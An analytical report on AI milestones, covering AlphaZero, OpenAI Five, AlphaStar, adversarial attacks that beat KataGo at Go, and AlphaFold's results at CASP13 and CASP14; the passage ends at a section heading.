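AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on 5,000 TPU chips. Newspapers emphasized the short time, but those four hours amount to 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. In Go, AlphaZero's opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so the match doesn't show whether AlphaZero could beat the stronger 40-day version.

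In chess, AlphaZero won about 26 games for every one it lost to Stockfish, but so many games were drawn that the Elo gap is only about 52 points. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had earlier reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which implies a gap of about 100 points. Those games allowed one minute per move. AlphaZero's apparent lead was only half as large in the later match, which was played under fairer conditions. DeepMind gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds per move and ran Stockfish on as many processor cores as it had used in the computer championship.

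The two programs still ran on unequal hardware, which was unavoidable because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and DeepMind had designed AlphaZero to run on them. AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, but AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. This suggests that AlphaZero was better at choosing which positions to examine, but it does not show how the two methods compare when given equal computing resources.

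### A general method that produces specialised systems

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network was as specialised as Deep Blue. The one that beat Stockfish, for example, was trained only on chess.

Brundage had drawn this distinction in 2016, when he described progress in the field as "general approaches for building narrow systems". He added that such progress does not necessarily bring general systems much closer, because a general system has to transfer what it learns from one task to another. AlphaZero did not transfer learning between games, but trained for each one starting from random play.

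A general method is still valuable. Deep Blue's hand-written chess knowledge was useless for other games, whereas DeepMind could move from Go to chess by supplying the rules of chess and training for a few hours on 5,000 TPUs. AlphaZero is therefore stronger evidence than Deep Blue that success in one domain will spread to others.

The evidence covers only domains that resemble board games, with exact rules, a full view of the situation, a clear result, and practice that requires only computing. Few jobs outside games have all of these features. A doctor cannot treat the same patient a million times to learn which treatment works, and no set of rules gives the exact effect of each drug.

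### What people said ten years later

On the tenth anniversary of the Lee match in 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made large claims about its influence. In a March blog post, he wrote that the creative spark revealed by move 37 was now driving advances toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board, according to 경향신문's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃*. When he met Lee again in Seoul in April, he described AlphaGo as an early example of an AI agent, according to The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026).

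Hassabis has an obvious interest in this account, and it is only partly right. The language models that came to dominate AI first learned from people's writing, which is much closer to AlphaGo's imitation stage than to AlphaGo Zero. Developers later added reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaGo's self-play. It has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer and the tasks are most like a board game.

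Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, writes that AlphaGo was made of "fairly standard pieces", most of which her students already know. She largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it a very simple program. Her account is consistent with Brundage's correction, since much of AlphaGo's strength came from combining known methods well and running them on far more hardware than anyone had used for Go before.

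Lee spoke mostly about the game. "After AI, the core concepts of Go changed," he said in Seoul, adding that AlphaGo had made him realise how little of Go people had seen. He also said that AI could be a partner for humanity, but that people needed to be careful not to lose control of it.

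## Limits of the wins: Dota 2, StarCraft II and attacks on Go programs

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units, and everyone acts at once. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI built a program for Dota 2 and DeepMind built one for StarCraft II, and both beat top professionals. But the matches left out parts of the game or gave the program advantages that no human has, and there were too few matches to show whether a determined opponent could find a reliable way to win. Other researchers later looked for a reliable way to beat a Go program far stronger than any human, and found a strategy that won almost every time.

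### OpenAI Five and the world champions

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opponent's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network controlled a team's five heroes. They made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The network chose each action directly, without AlphaGo's look-ahead search. It learned by playing against itself, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

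On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose its first line-up to exploit what it saw as the program's weaknesses.

An earlier version had lost to professionals in 2018. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute, and said it had expected to need new algorithms but had mostly needed scale. By the time of the match, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would have played about four. Berner and colleagues estimated the compute at 770±50 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 7 × 10^22 calculations. Much of that compute was used to change the program as the project developed. OpenAI later trained a second version from scratch with the finished design,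 using 150 petaflop/s-days. The second version won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of teams, fewer than one in four billion of the pairings that 117 heroes allow. Many pairings play alike, so that fraction exaggerates the gap, but OpenAI's experience suggests the restriction mattered. OpenAI had expanded from 5 heroes to 18 with little slowdown in training. When it tried up to 25, several weeks of training brought play with the new heroes to about the 95th percentile of Dota players, well short of professional level. OpenAI thought it could fix this shortfall, but retired the program from competition after the match.

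OpenAI had also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once, and it used hand-written rules for decisions such as the order in which heroes bought items. At every step, the program received data on everything its team could see, while a human has to click around the map to find the same information.

Berner and colleagues accept that one match against champions does not prove a broad understanding of the game. Clever strategies could beat OpenAI's earlier one-on-one program, so from 18 to 21 April OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five to find out whether it had the same weakness. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play began. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

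Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 beat the program, winning 42 games between them. These totals don't show whether any team had found a reliable way to win. For example, 28 of the teams could have won once each, and the other team could have won 14 times with a trick that never failed. The program's overall win rate would still have been 99.4%, because it played thousands of games against everyone else.

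### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three "races", which have different units and need different strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published on 24 January, reported that its program had beaten two professionals in December 2018. It won 5–0 against both Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who was one of the strongest players in the world.

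All ten games used one map and one race, Protoss, which was not the race TLO played professionally. DeepMind also used a different agent (a separately trained version of the program) in each game, so neither player could learn an opponent's habits from one game to the next.

Players and journalists questioned whether AlphaStar had won by acting faster than its opponents. DeepMind said it averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* advised readers to treat such claims sceptically. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

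A program's average action rate matters less than its bursts because a few seconds can decide a battle. Suppose a program averages 280 actions a minute over a ten-minute game, or 2,800 in total. Five seconds at 1,200 actions a minute would use only 100 of them, but in those seconds the program could control its army more precisely than any human could.

The other complaint was that AlphaStar could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, as if it were playing zoomed out. A human sees one screen at a time and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. DeepMind replied that its agents still shifted their attention about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did.

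DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft fan site, describes how MaNa scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which overpowered AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers. A reader commented that a fairer headline would have given two scores, 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

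DeepMind nevertheless concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, because the camera version was almost as strong as the other version on its internal leaderboard. But that leaderboard ranked agents by their games against each other, so it was weak evidence about play against humans. The camera version's single loss was also weak evidence, because a program with a 75% chance of winning each game still loses one in four on average, and this version had trained for only seven days. Nobody could tell from the January results how much of the 10–0 score came from better decisions and how much from a better view.

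### The second test, on the public ladder

DeepMind consulted professional players about fairer conditions and ran a larger test. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported the results in October 2019. The new agents viewed the game through an in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. DeepMind trained one agent for each race and entered them anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public server, where the usual matchmaking system chose their opponents.

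AlphaStar's agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. This put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, so about 180 players still ranked higher. Training took 44 days, with 12 agents learning at once on 32 TPUs each, or about 400,000 TPU-hours in total.

This was an excellent result, but more modest than 10–0 against professionals had suggested. TLO's last 200 games gave him a rating of 6,334, higher than those of all three agents. By the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used, he would be expected to win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. In January, DeepMind had estimated a rating of nearly 7,000 for the agents that beat MaNa. The difference may come partly from how DeepMind made that estimate and partly from the tighter limits.

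The second test fully resolved the complaint about the camera and mostly resolved the one about speed. Depending on the race, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute and humans between 234 and 317. AlphaStar's fastest burst was 1,192 a minute, compared with 4,199 for humans. AlphaStar could still have an advantage at the same action rate, because many human actions are redundant clicks and a computer can carry out a different action precisely at every step. TLO judged that the agents played fairly and did not feel superhuman, although he was also an author of the paper. The test covered all three races but only four of the seven maps then in use, because the game's publisher had changed the selection a few weeks earlier.

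The ladder test did not show whether players could learn to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. Opponents did not know when they were playing it, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing when the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October post on the new agents, MaNa says he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

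DeepMind had tried to remove such weaknesses during training. Self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, when a program learns to beat its latest version and forgets how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore added "exploiters", agents trained to find flaws in the main agents, which then had to learn to fix them. In the tournament between all the agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among the main agents alone. The main agents had become much more consistent, at least against the kinds of attack that the exploiters had found.

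### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for this kind of weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days using a method like AlphaZero's.

The team adapted self-play for the attack. They froze KataGo so it could not learn, and trained a second program, the attacker, in games against it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running a copy of the network but not access to the numbers inside it. The attacker started from random play and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

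The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The team added that rule and trained a new attacker.

The second attack was much more serious. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

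The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against it at ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on an expensive home computer. Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

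The attacker was otherwise a terrible Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. Its 97.3% score against KataGo implies an Elo rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's, yet it loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. Elo ratings reduce each player's strength to a single number, so they cannot represent three players who each beat the next in a circle.

People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS. He won more than 90% of his games. He also won after giving the bot nine free moves, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the method against several other strong programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

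DeepMind's method has shown a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues report that a team led by Finbarr Timbers attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 KataGo could beat the original attacker almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move.

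Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two of their own. In one, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat that attacker. In the other, they trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that such a network might misjudge large groups for that reason.

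They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
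| After nine rounds | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and the differences hardly matter to a human defender. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

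The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the program lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already played. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks on KataGo require impractical amounts of compute. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little compute. However, each defence gave too little protection beyond the examples in its training.

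At 512 simulations, the vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, so the convolutional network is probably not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces a strategy it would not choose, and the ring strategy works badly against almost all other opponents.

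### Average and worst-case performance

A program's average performance is its expected score against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case performance is its score against whichever opponent does best against it, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against opponents who use the ring attack. If one opponent in 10,000 uses the attack, KataGo's average score falls only from 99.90% to 99.89%, but its worst-case score is at most 3%.

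The famous matches measured something close to average performance, even when the opponents were champions. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie tried to win by playing good Go, which does not include the ring attack. Even AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins are therefore almost no evidence about hidden weaknesses, because a program with a flaw like KataGo's would also have won all 60 games if none of its opponents knew about the flaw.

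Such losses arguably require a dedicated search and hardly ever happen in ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. The ring attack makes almost no difference to a player who uses KataGo to review games. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

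The reply works as long as nobody has a reason to look for the weakness. The search took a lot of computation, but it had to be done only once. After that, Pelrine needed only game records, and other people could use the method against programs the researchers had never trained on. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading as a field where similar failures could do serious harm. A rival trader could profit from finding such a weakness, so years without an accident would be poor evidence that none existed.

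The attack changes what people can conclude from KataGo's strength, even if nobody ever uses it again. It shows that a program can be far better than humans at Go overall and still be worse than them at part of it. Deciding whether a group of stones is safe is a basic skill, and KataGo lacked it for one kind of shape. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring. Wu had been training KataGo on such positions for well over a year when a new attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo.

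## Protein structure: AlphaFold at CASP13 and CASP14

Predicting protein structure was a different kind of problem for DeepMind from playing games. There is no opponent, and self-play cannot produce new examples because only laboratory experiments can determine a protein's real shape.

Each place in the chain can hold one of 20 types of amino acid, and a program has to predict the position of every atom after the chain has folded. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that trying every possible arrangement would take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers therefore looked for shortcuts. Simulating the forces between atoms proved too slow and too inexact even for proteins of moderate size. Using a related protein with a measured structure as a template worked well when the two were closely related. The difficult proteins were those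 with no known relative, which CASP scores as a separate category.

### Why CASP is strong evidence

Groups that enter CASP do not control the test, whereas OpenAI limited its Dota match to 17 heroes and DeepMind played its first StarCraft matches on one map. According to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the 2020 contest, groups usually have three weeks to return a predicted structure for each protein whose structure is unpublished, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which group made which prediction (*Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*).

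These rules address several problems in the earlier cases. Groups cannot train on the answers because nobody has published them. They cannot choose easy proteins, and they cannot hide their failures, because the organisers publish every prediction. The organisers also cancel targets when relevant information comes out early. In 2018 they cancelled eight of 75 proposed targets, either for this reason or because the structure was not ready, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*.

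CASP is less reliable for measuring progress over time, because each contest covers only a few dozen proteins and their difficulty varies. The 2020 contest had 52 proteins and complexes, which the organisers divided into 96 units for scoring. Most units were domains, compact parts of a protein that fold more or less independently.

### Slow progress, then a useful clue

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist then at Harvard, competed in CASP13 and wrote a widely read account of the contest, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He wrote that the best scores on the hardest proteins had barely changed for about ten years before 2012.

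Progress in predicting protein structure came from evolutionary data. Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 20 larger, the protein may no longer pack properly unless residue 75 becomes smaller. Related proteins in different species therefore tend to keep pairs that fit together. Researchers line up the related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position. Two columns that change together suggest that the residues at those positions are close in space.

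CASP has tested contact predictions since 1996. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the contacts that groups predicted most confidently were correct, even though sequence databases grew enormously. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the rise to just under 50% in 2016 to better statistical methods. Deep learning then raised the figure to about 70% in 2018.

### CASP13: the first AlphaFold

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, as group A7D, with a team of about ten. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues) describes three versions of the system, all guided by a neural network that predicted distances between pairs of residues.

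Most earlier methods predicted only whether two residues touched. AlphaFold's network gave a probability for each range of distances, and the program turned these probabilities into a cost, roughly

cost of a distance = −log(p / p0)

where p is the network's probability for that distance and p0 is how common the distance is in general. If p0 is 10%, a distance that the network considers 70% likely has a cost of −1.9, and one that it considers 2% likely has a cost of +1.6. The program added up the costs for all pairs, together with a simple physical model, and adjusted the chain in small steps to reduce the total. DeepMind had tried more complicated ways of folding the chain and found, halfway through the contest, that this one was good enough.

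AlphaFold came first at CASP13. AlQuraishi called its advance on the hardest proteins roughly "two CASPs in one", or more exactly 1.8 times the recent average gain. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post about AlQuraishi's account, reports that GDT_TS rose from 40 to about 58. If those 18 points were 1.8 times the average gain, the average was ten points per contest. The second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly the expected amount, which would put its score at about 50.

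A score of 58 usually means that the overall fold is right but many details are wrong. AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. Other groups had also adopted deep learning. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), a report on the 2018 contest, credits the year's "dramatic progress" to the use of deep learning to predict distances.

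### CASP14: AlphaFold 2

DeepMind returned in 2020 with an entirely different system, AlphaFold 2. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, according to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). It scored above 70 on 87 of 92 domains and above 90 on 58 of them, counting the best of the five predictions CASP allows for each target. Counting only the prediction DeepMind had ranked first made little difference, lowering the average score from 88.8 to 88.0.

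For the proteins with no detectable relative, three quarters of the best predictions scored 80 or more and about 30% scored above 90, so the median was in the 80s. AlphaFold 2 made nearly all of these predictions, since other groups outscored it on only four targets in the whole contest.

Errors in ångströms show the gap to the next-best group, David Baker's at the University of Washington, more clearly. The usual measure is the root-mean-square deviation,

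RMSD = √(average of d²)

where d is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, so that a few loose ends do not dominate the figure.

| Typical error in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Next-best group |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
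| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error was less than the width of an atom. The omission makes the result look somewhat better than it was. AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, gives a median backbone error of about 1.6 ångströms.

News reports of the result often cited the assessors' ranking, in which AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the next group 90.8. These totals are sums of z-scores, which measure how far a prediction lies above the average entry for the same protein. The totals measure by how much AlphaFold 2 beat the other groups, but not how close any group came to the correct structure.

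DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention, and its researchers changed the procedure for a few targets. One was a chain of 2,180 residues, far longer than the 256-residue pieces the network had trained on, and parts of the first prediction came out unfolded. The team predicted sections separately and used the results as templates for the whole chain. Interventions on three targets raised the average score across the contest by 1.14 points. By the end of the contest, DeepMind had retrained the network on longer pieces, and the automatic system did almost exactly as well without intervention.

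Some of the remaining disagreement came from the laboratory structures. Two of AlphaFold 2's three worst scores were for proteins measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which often gives a less definite structure than X-rays. Other researchers reanalysed the data for one of them, and AlphaFold 2's prediction scored 89 against their new structure. The third low score was for part of a bacterial flagellum, whose shape depends on neighbouring copies of the protein, but AlphaFold 2 had only a single chain as input. In seven other targets, an assessor examined 105 residues where the best predictions differed from the measured structure and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position.

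AlphaFold 2 was accurate on proteins outside CASP14, so a lucky set of targets cannot explain its contest result either. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains whose structures laboratories published after its training cutoff and that had no close relative in the training data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, compared with 0.96 in the contest. The figure is higher partly because it covers whole chains, where a small error in the angle between two domains moves many atoms.

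### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching sequence databases for relatives of the protein and aligning them. The largest database covers about 2.2 billion sequences. It can also use a few measured structures of related proteins as templates, if any exist. Earlier systems reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of columns before passing it to the neural network. AlphaFold 2's network works on the aligned sequences themselves, which preserves patterns that involve three or more residues.

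The network stores its information in two tables, the alignment and a map with an entry for every pair of residues. For a protein of 300 residues, the map has 90,000 entries. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of calculation, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer. In each block, alignment columns that change together alter the corresponding entries in the pair map, and the pair map in turn affects which parts of the alignment get the most weight in the next calculation. This weighting uses attention, a method that had already succeeded in language processing.

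Each block also makes the pair map more consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. The network therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both residues to a third. The designers built these triangles of residues into the network, which learned from data how to use them to update the entries.

The structure module then turns the result into positions in space. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. At first it does not force neighbouring residues to stay joined, so it can correct one part of the chain without moving the rest. It also calculates the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another. A final step uses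 a physical model to remove impossible bonds and overlaps, but does not improve accuracy by the usual scores.

The output then goes back into the network as input. Jumper and colleagues tracked the predicted structure through four passes of 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures. For an easy protein, the network reached the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed nearly all 192 steps. Along with the atoms' positions, the network outputs a confidence score for each residue, and DeepMind used these scores to rank its predictions.

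During training, the main penalty compares the predicted structure with the measured one from the viewpoint of each residue in turn:

penalty = average over residues k and atoms i of min(d(k,i), cap)

Here d(k,i) is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i after the two structures are lined up at residue k. The cap keeps a few very large errors from dominating. The network also learned how related sequences vary by predicting hidden residues in the alignment.

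The measured structures used to train AlphaFold 2 came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and were released by 30 April 2018. Laboratories had by then measured the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, a small number for a network of this kind. DeepMind therefore trained an initial network and used it to predict structures for 355,993 protein sequences without measured structures. It then trained the final network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. This was the closest AlphaFold 2 came to self-play, although the initial network was trained on laboratory data.

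AlphaFold 2 was trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours, less than a tenth of AlphaStar's roughly 400,000 TPU-hours. This figure covers only one training run. DeepMind used five trained networks in the contest and must have run many experiments before settling on the design.

### How large was the jump?

Measuring the jump in years, as AI Impacts does, requires an earlier trend. For the hardest proteins, the chart figures imply an average score of about 20 in 2012, 40 in 2016 and 58 in 2018. The 2012 figure is inferred from AlQuraishi's ratio and may be too low, because it is suspiciously close to the random level. He describes the ten years before 2012 as flat, which puts 2002 at about 20 as well. The organisers' trend line for the best predictions rose at the difficult end from just above 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020. The 2020 calculations below round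 the 2018 score to 60.

| Contest | Measure | Trend starts in | Earlier progress | Latest gain | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GDT_TS | 2012 | 5 points a year | 18 points | 1.6 |
| 2018 | GDT_TS | 2002 | 1.4 points a year | 18 points | 10.6 |
| 2020 | GDT_TS | 2016 | 10 points a year | 25 points | 0.5 |
| 2020 | GDT_TS | 2012 | 6.7 points a year | 25 points | 1.8 |
| 2020 | GDT_TS | 2002 | 2.5 points a year | 25 points | 8 |
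| 2020 | Shortfall from 100 | 2012 | halved in 6 years | 1.4 halvings | 6.5 |

AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 was either half a year or eight years ahead of the trend, depending on the year the trend starts. Starting in 2016 counts the first AlphaFold as part of the normal trend, which hides much of DeepMind's effect, while starting in 2002 includes a decade in which the methods hardly worked.

The last row shows the remaining error, measured as the shortfall from a perfect score. It fell from 80 to 40 between 2012 and 2018, and then to 15 in the next two years. This is arguably the better measure near the top of the scale, where each extra point requires getting finer details right. Progress was also faster than AlQuraishi expected in 2018, when he thought scores above 90 for most targets were about ten years away; they arrived in two.

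Other measures give very different results. The accuracy of contact predictions did not improve between 2018 and 2020, so by that measure progress was two years behind schedule when AlphaFold 2 competed. The organisers suspect this is because groups had moved on to predicting distances. The big jump in contact accuracy came in 2016, after 14 years without progress, and few people outside the field heard about it.

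The first AlphaFold was probably one or two years early, and AlphaFold 2 six to nine. Neither clearly reaches the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. The earlier record was also flat for a decade and then steep, which is too uneven to count as an established trend.

### AlQuraishi's two assessments

In December 2018, AlQuraishi judged that the first AlphaFold had made an unusual but not revolutionary advance. He pointed out that academic groups had made about as much progress between 2014 and 2016, from a lower starting point, with hardly any headlines. He also warned that GDT_TS mainly reflects the overall shape. On a stricter version of the score, which halves the distance cutoffs, the best groups were much further from a solution. He thought the overall shapes might be solved in about four years if the trend continued, but saw no real reason to assume it would. He suspected people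 had left the contest a little too optimistic, because the field would gain DeepMind's excellent engineering only once.

Two years later he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." On hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he had guessed a median score of about 80. He had expected typical backbone error to reach 4 ångströms by 2022. AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of that forecast, but he notes that the next-best group in 2020 was about on track for it.

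AlQuraishi had good reason to play the result down. He had spent years on a competing approach, which did badly in 2018, and he wrote that AlphaFold 2 had made parts of his research obsolete, so his praise is better evidence than DeepMind's. He also sharply criticised DeepMind for giving almost no detail about the method in its talk at the 2020 conference. The organisers agree that the talk fell short of their usual standard, although DeepMind published a full description and much of the code in 2021.

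### Ideas, people, computing and data

The public archive and earlier statistical methods were both essential, as Rothman (2023) notes in *Starting at Go*, an essay on AlphaFold's Lasker Award. Because every group could use the same archive, it cannot explain why AlphaFold 2's typical error was a third of its nearest rival's. More data had not been enough in the past either, since contact prediction stayed flat from 2000 to 2014.

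DeepMind collected its own large sequence database but released it, and several other teams in the contest used it. Removing this database lowered AlphaFold 2's average score by only 0.4 points. Removing both it and a second, similar database lowered the score by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins then had too few related sequences.

Computing power is a weaker explanation for AlphaFold 2's success than for AlphaGo's. AlQuraishi considered the training run large by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. He was more puzzled by the computing needed to make predictions, since DeepMind's chief executive had spoken of 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days per protein. DeepMind later found that much of this was unnecessary. Without repeating the calculation on different samples of the alignment, the system took about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 residues. When an academic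 project called OpenFold retrained the system, it reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of the training time, according to Understanding AI. On DeepMind's schedule, that would be about eight hours. Computing still mattered for the experiments that led to the design, and DeepMind has not said how much they used.

DeepMind's team was larger than a normal academic group, and the summary of AlphaFold 2 for the contest listed 18 people as joint first authors. But the organisers think the other entrants together probably had far more people and computers, divided among competing groups. AlQuraishi gives this division great weight. Academic groups tended to keep their methods secret until each contest was over, so they learned from one another only every two years. He says that in 2018 Zhang's group had a strong folding program and Jinbo Xu's had good distance predictions, and that combining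 the two might have rivalled AlphaFold. DeepMind's staff could share ideas every day and did not have to leave when they finished a degree.

New ideas contributed more to the 2020 result than to the 2018 one. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from engineering, and the organisers say that the system's methods clearly built on work by other CASP groups. For AlphaFold 2, they credit DeepMind with insights of its own, including the use of attention and a network that produces the atoms' positions directly. DeepMind removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed.

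Events after each contest also support this explanation. By 2020 other groups had clearly overtaken the first AlphaFold, although DeepMind had not released its code, and free public servers roughly matched it. In 2021 Baker's group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's. Rivals could not have caught up so quickly if their main obstacle had been a smaller team or less computing power. Ideas spread more easily than staff or computers, and knowing that a problem can be solved makes it easier to solve. Most plausibly, public data made the advance possible, and a well-organised team with ample computing power found the right design years before separate groups would have.

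### Was the problem "solved"?

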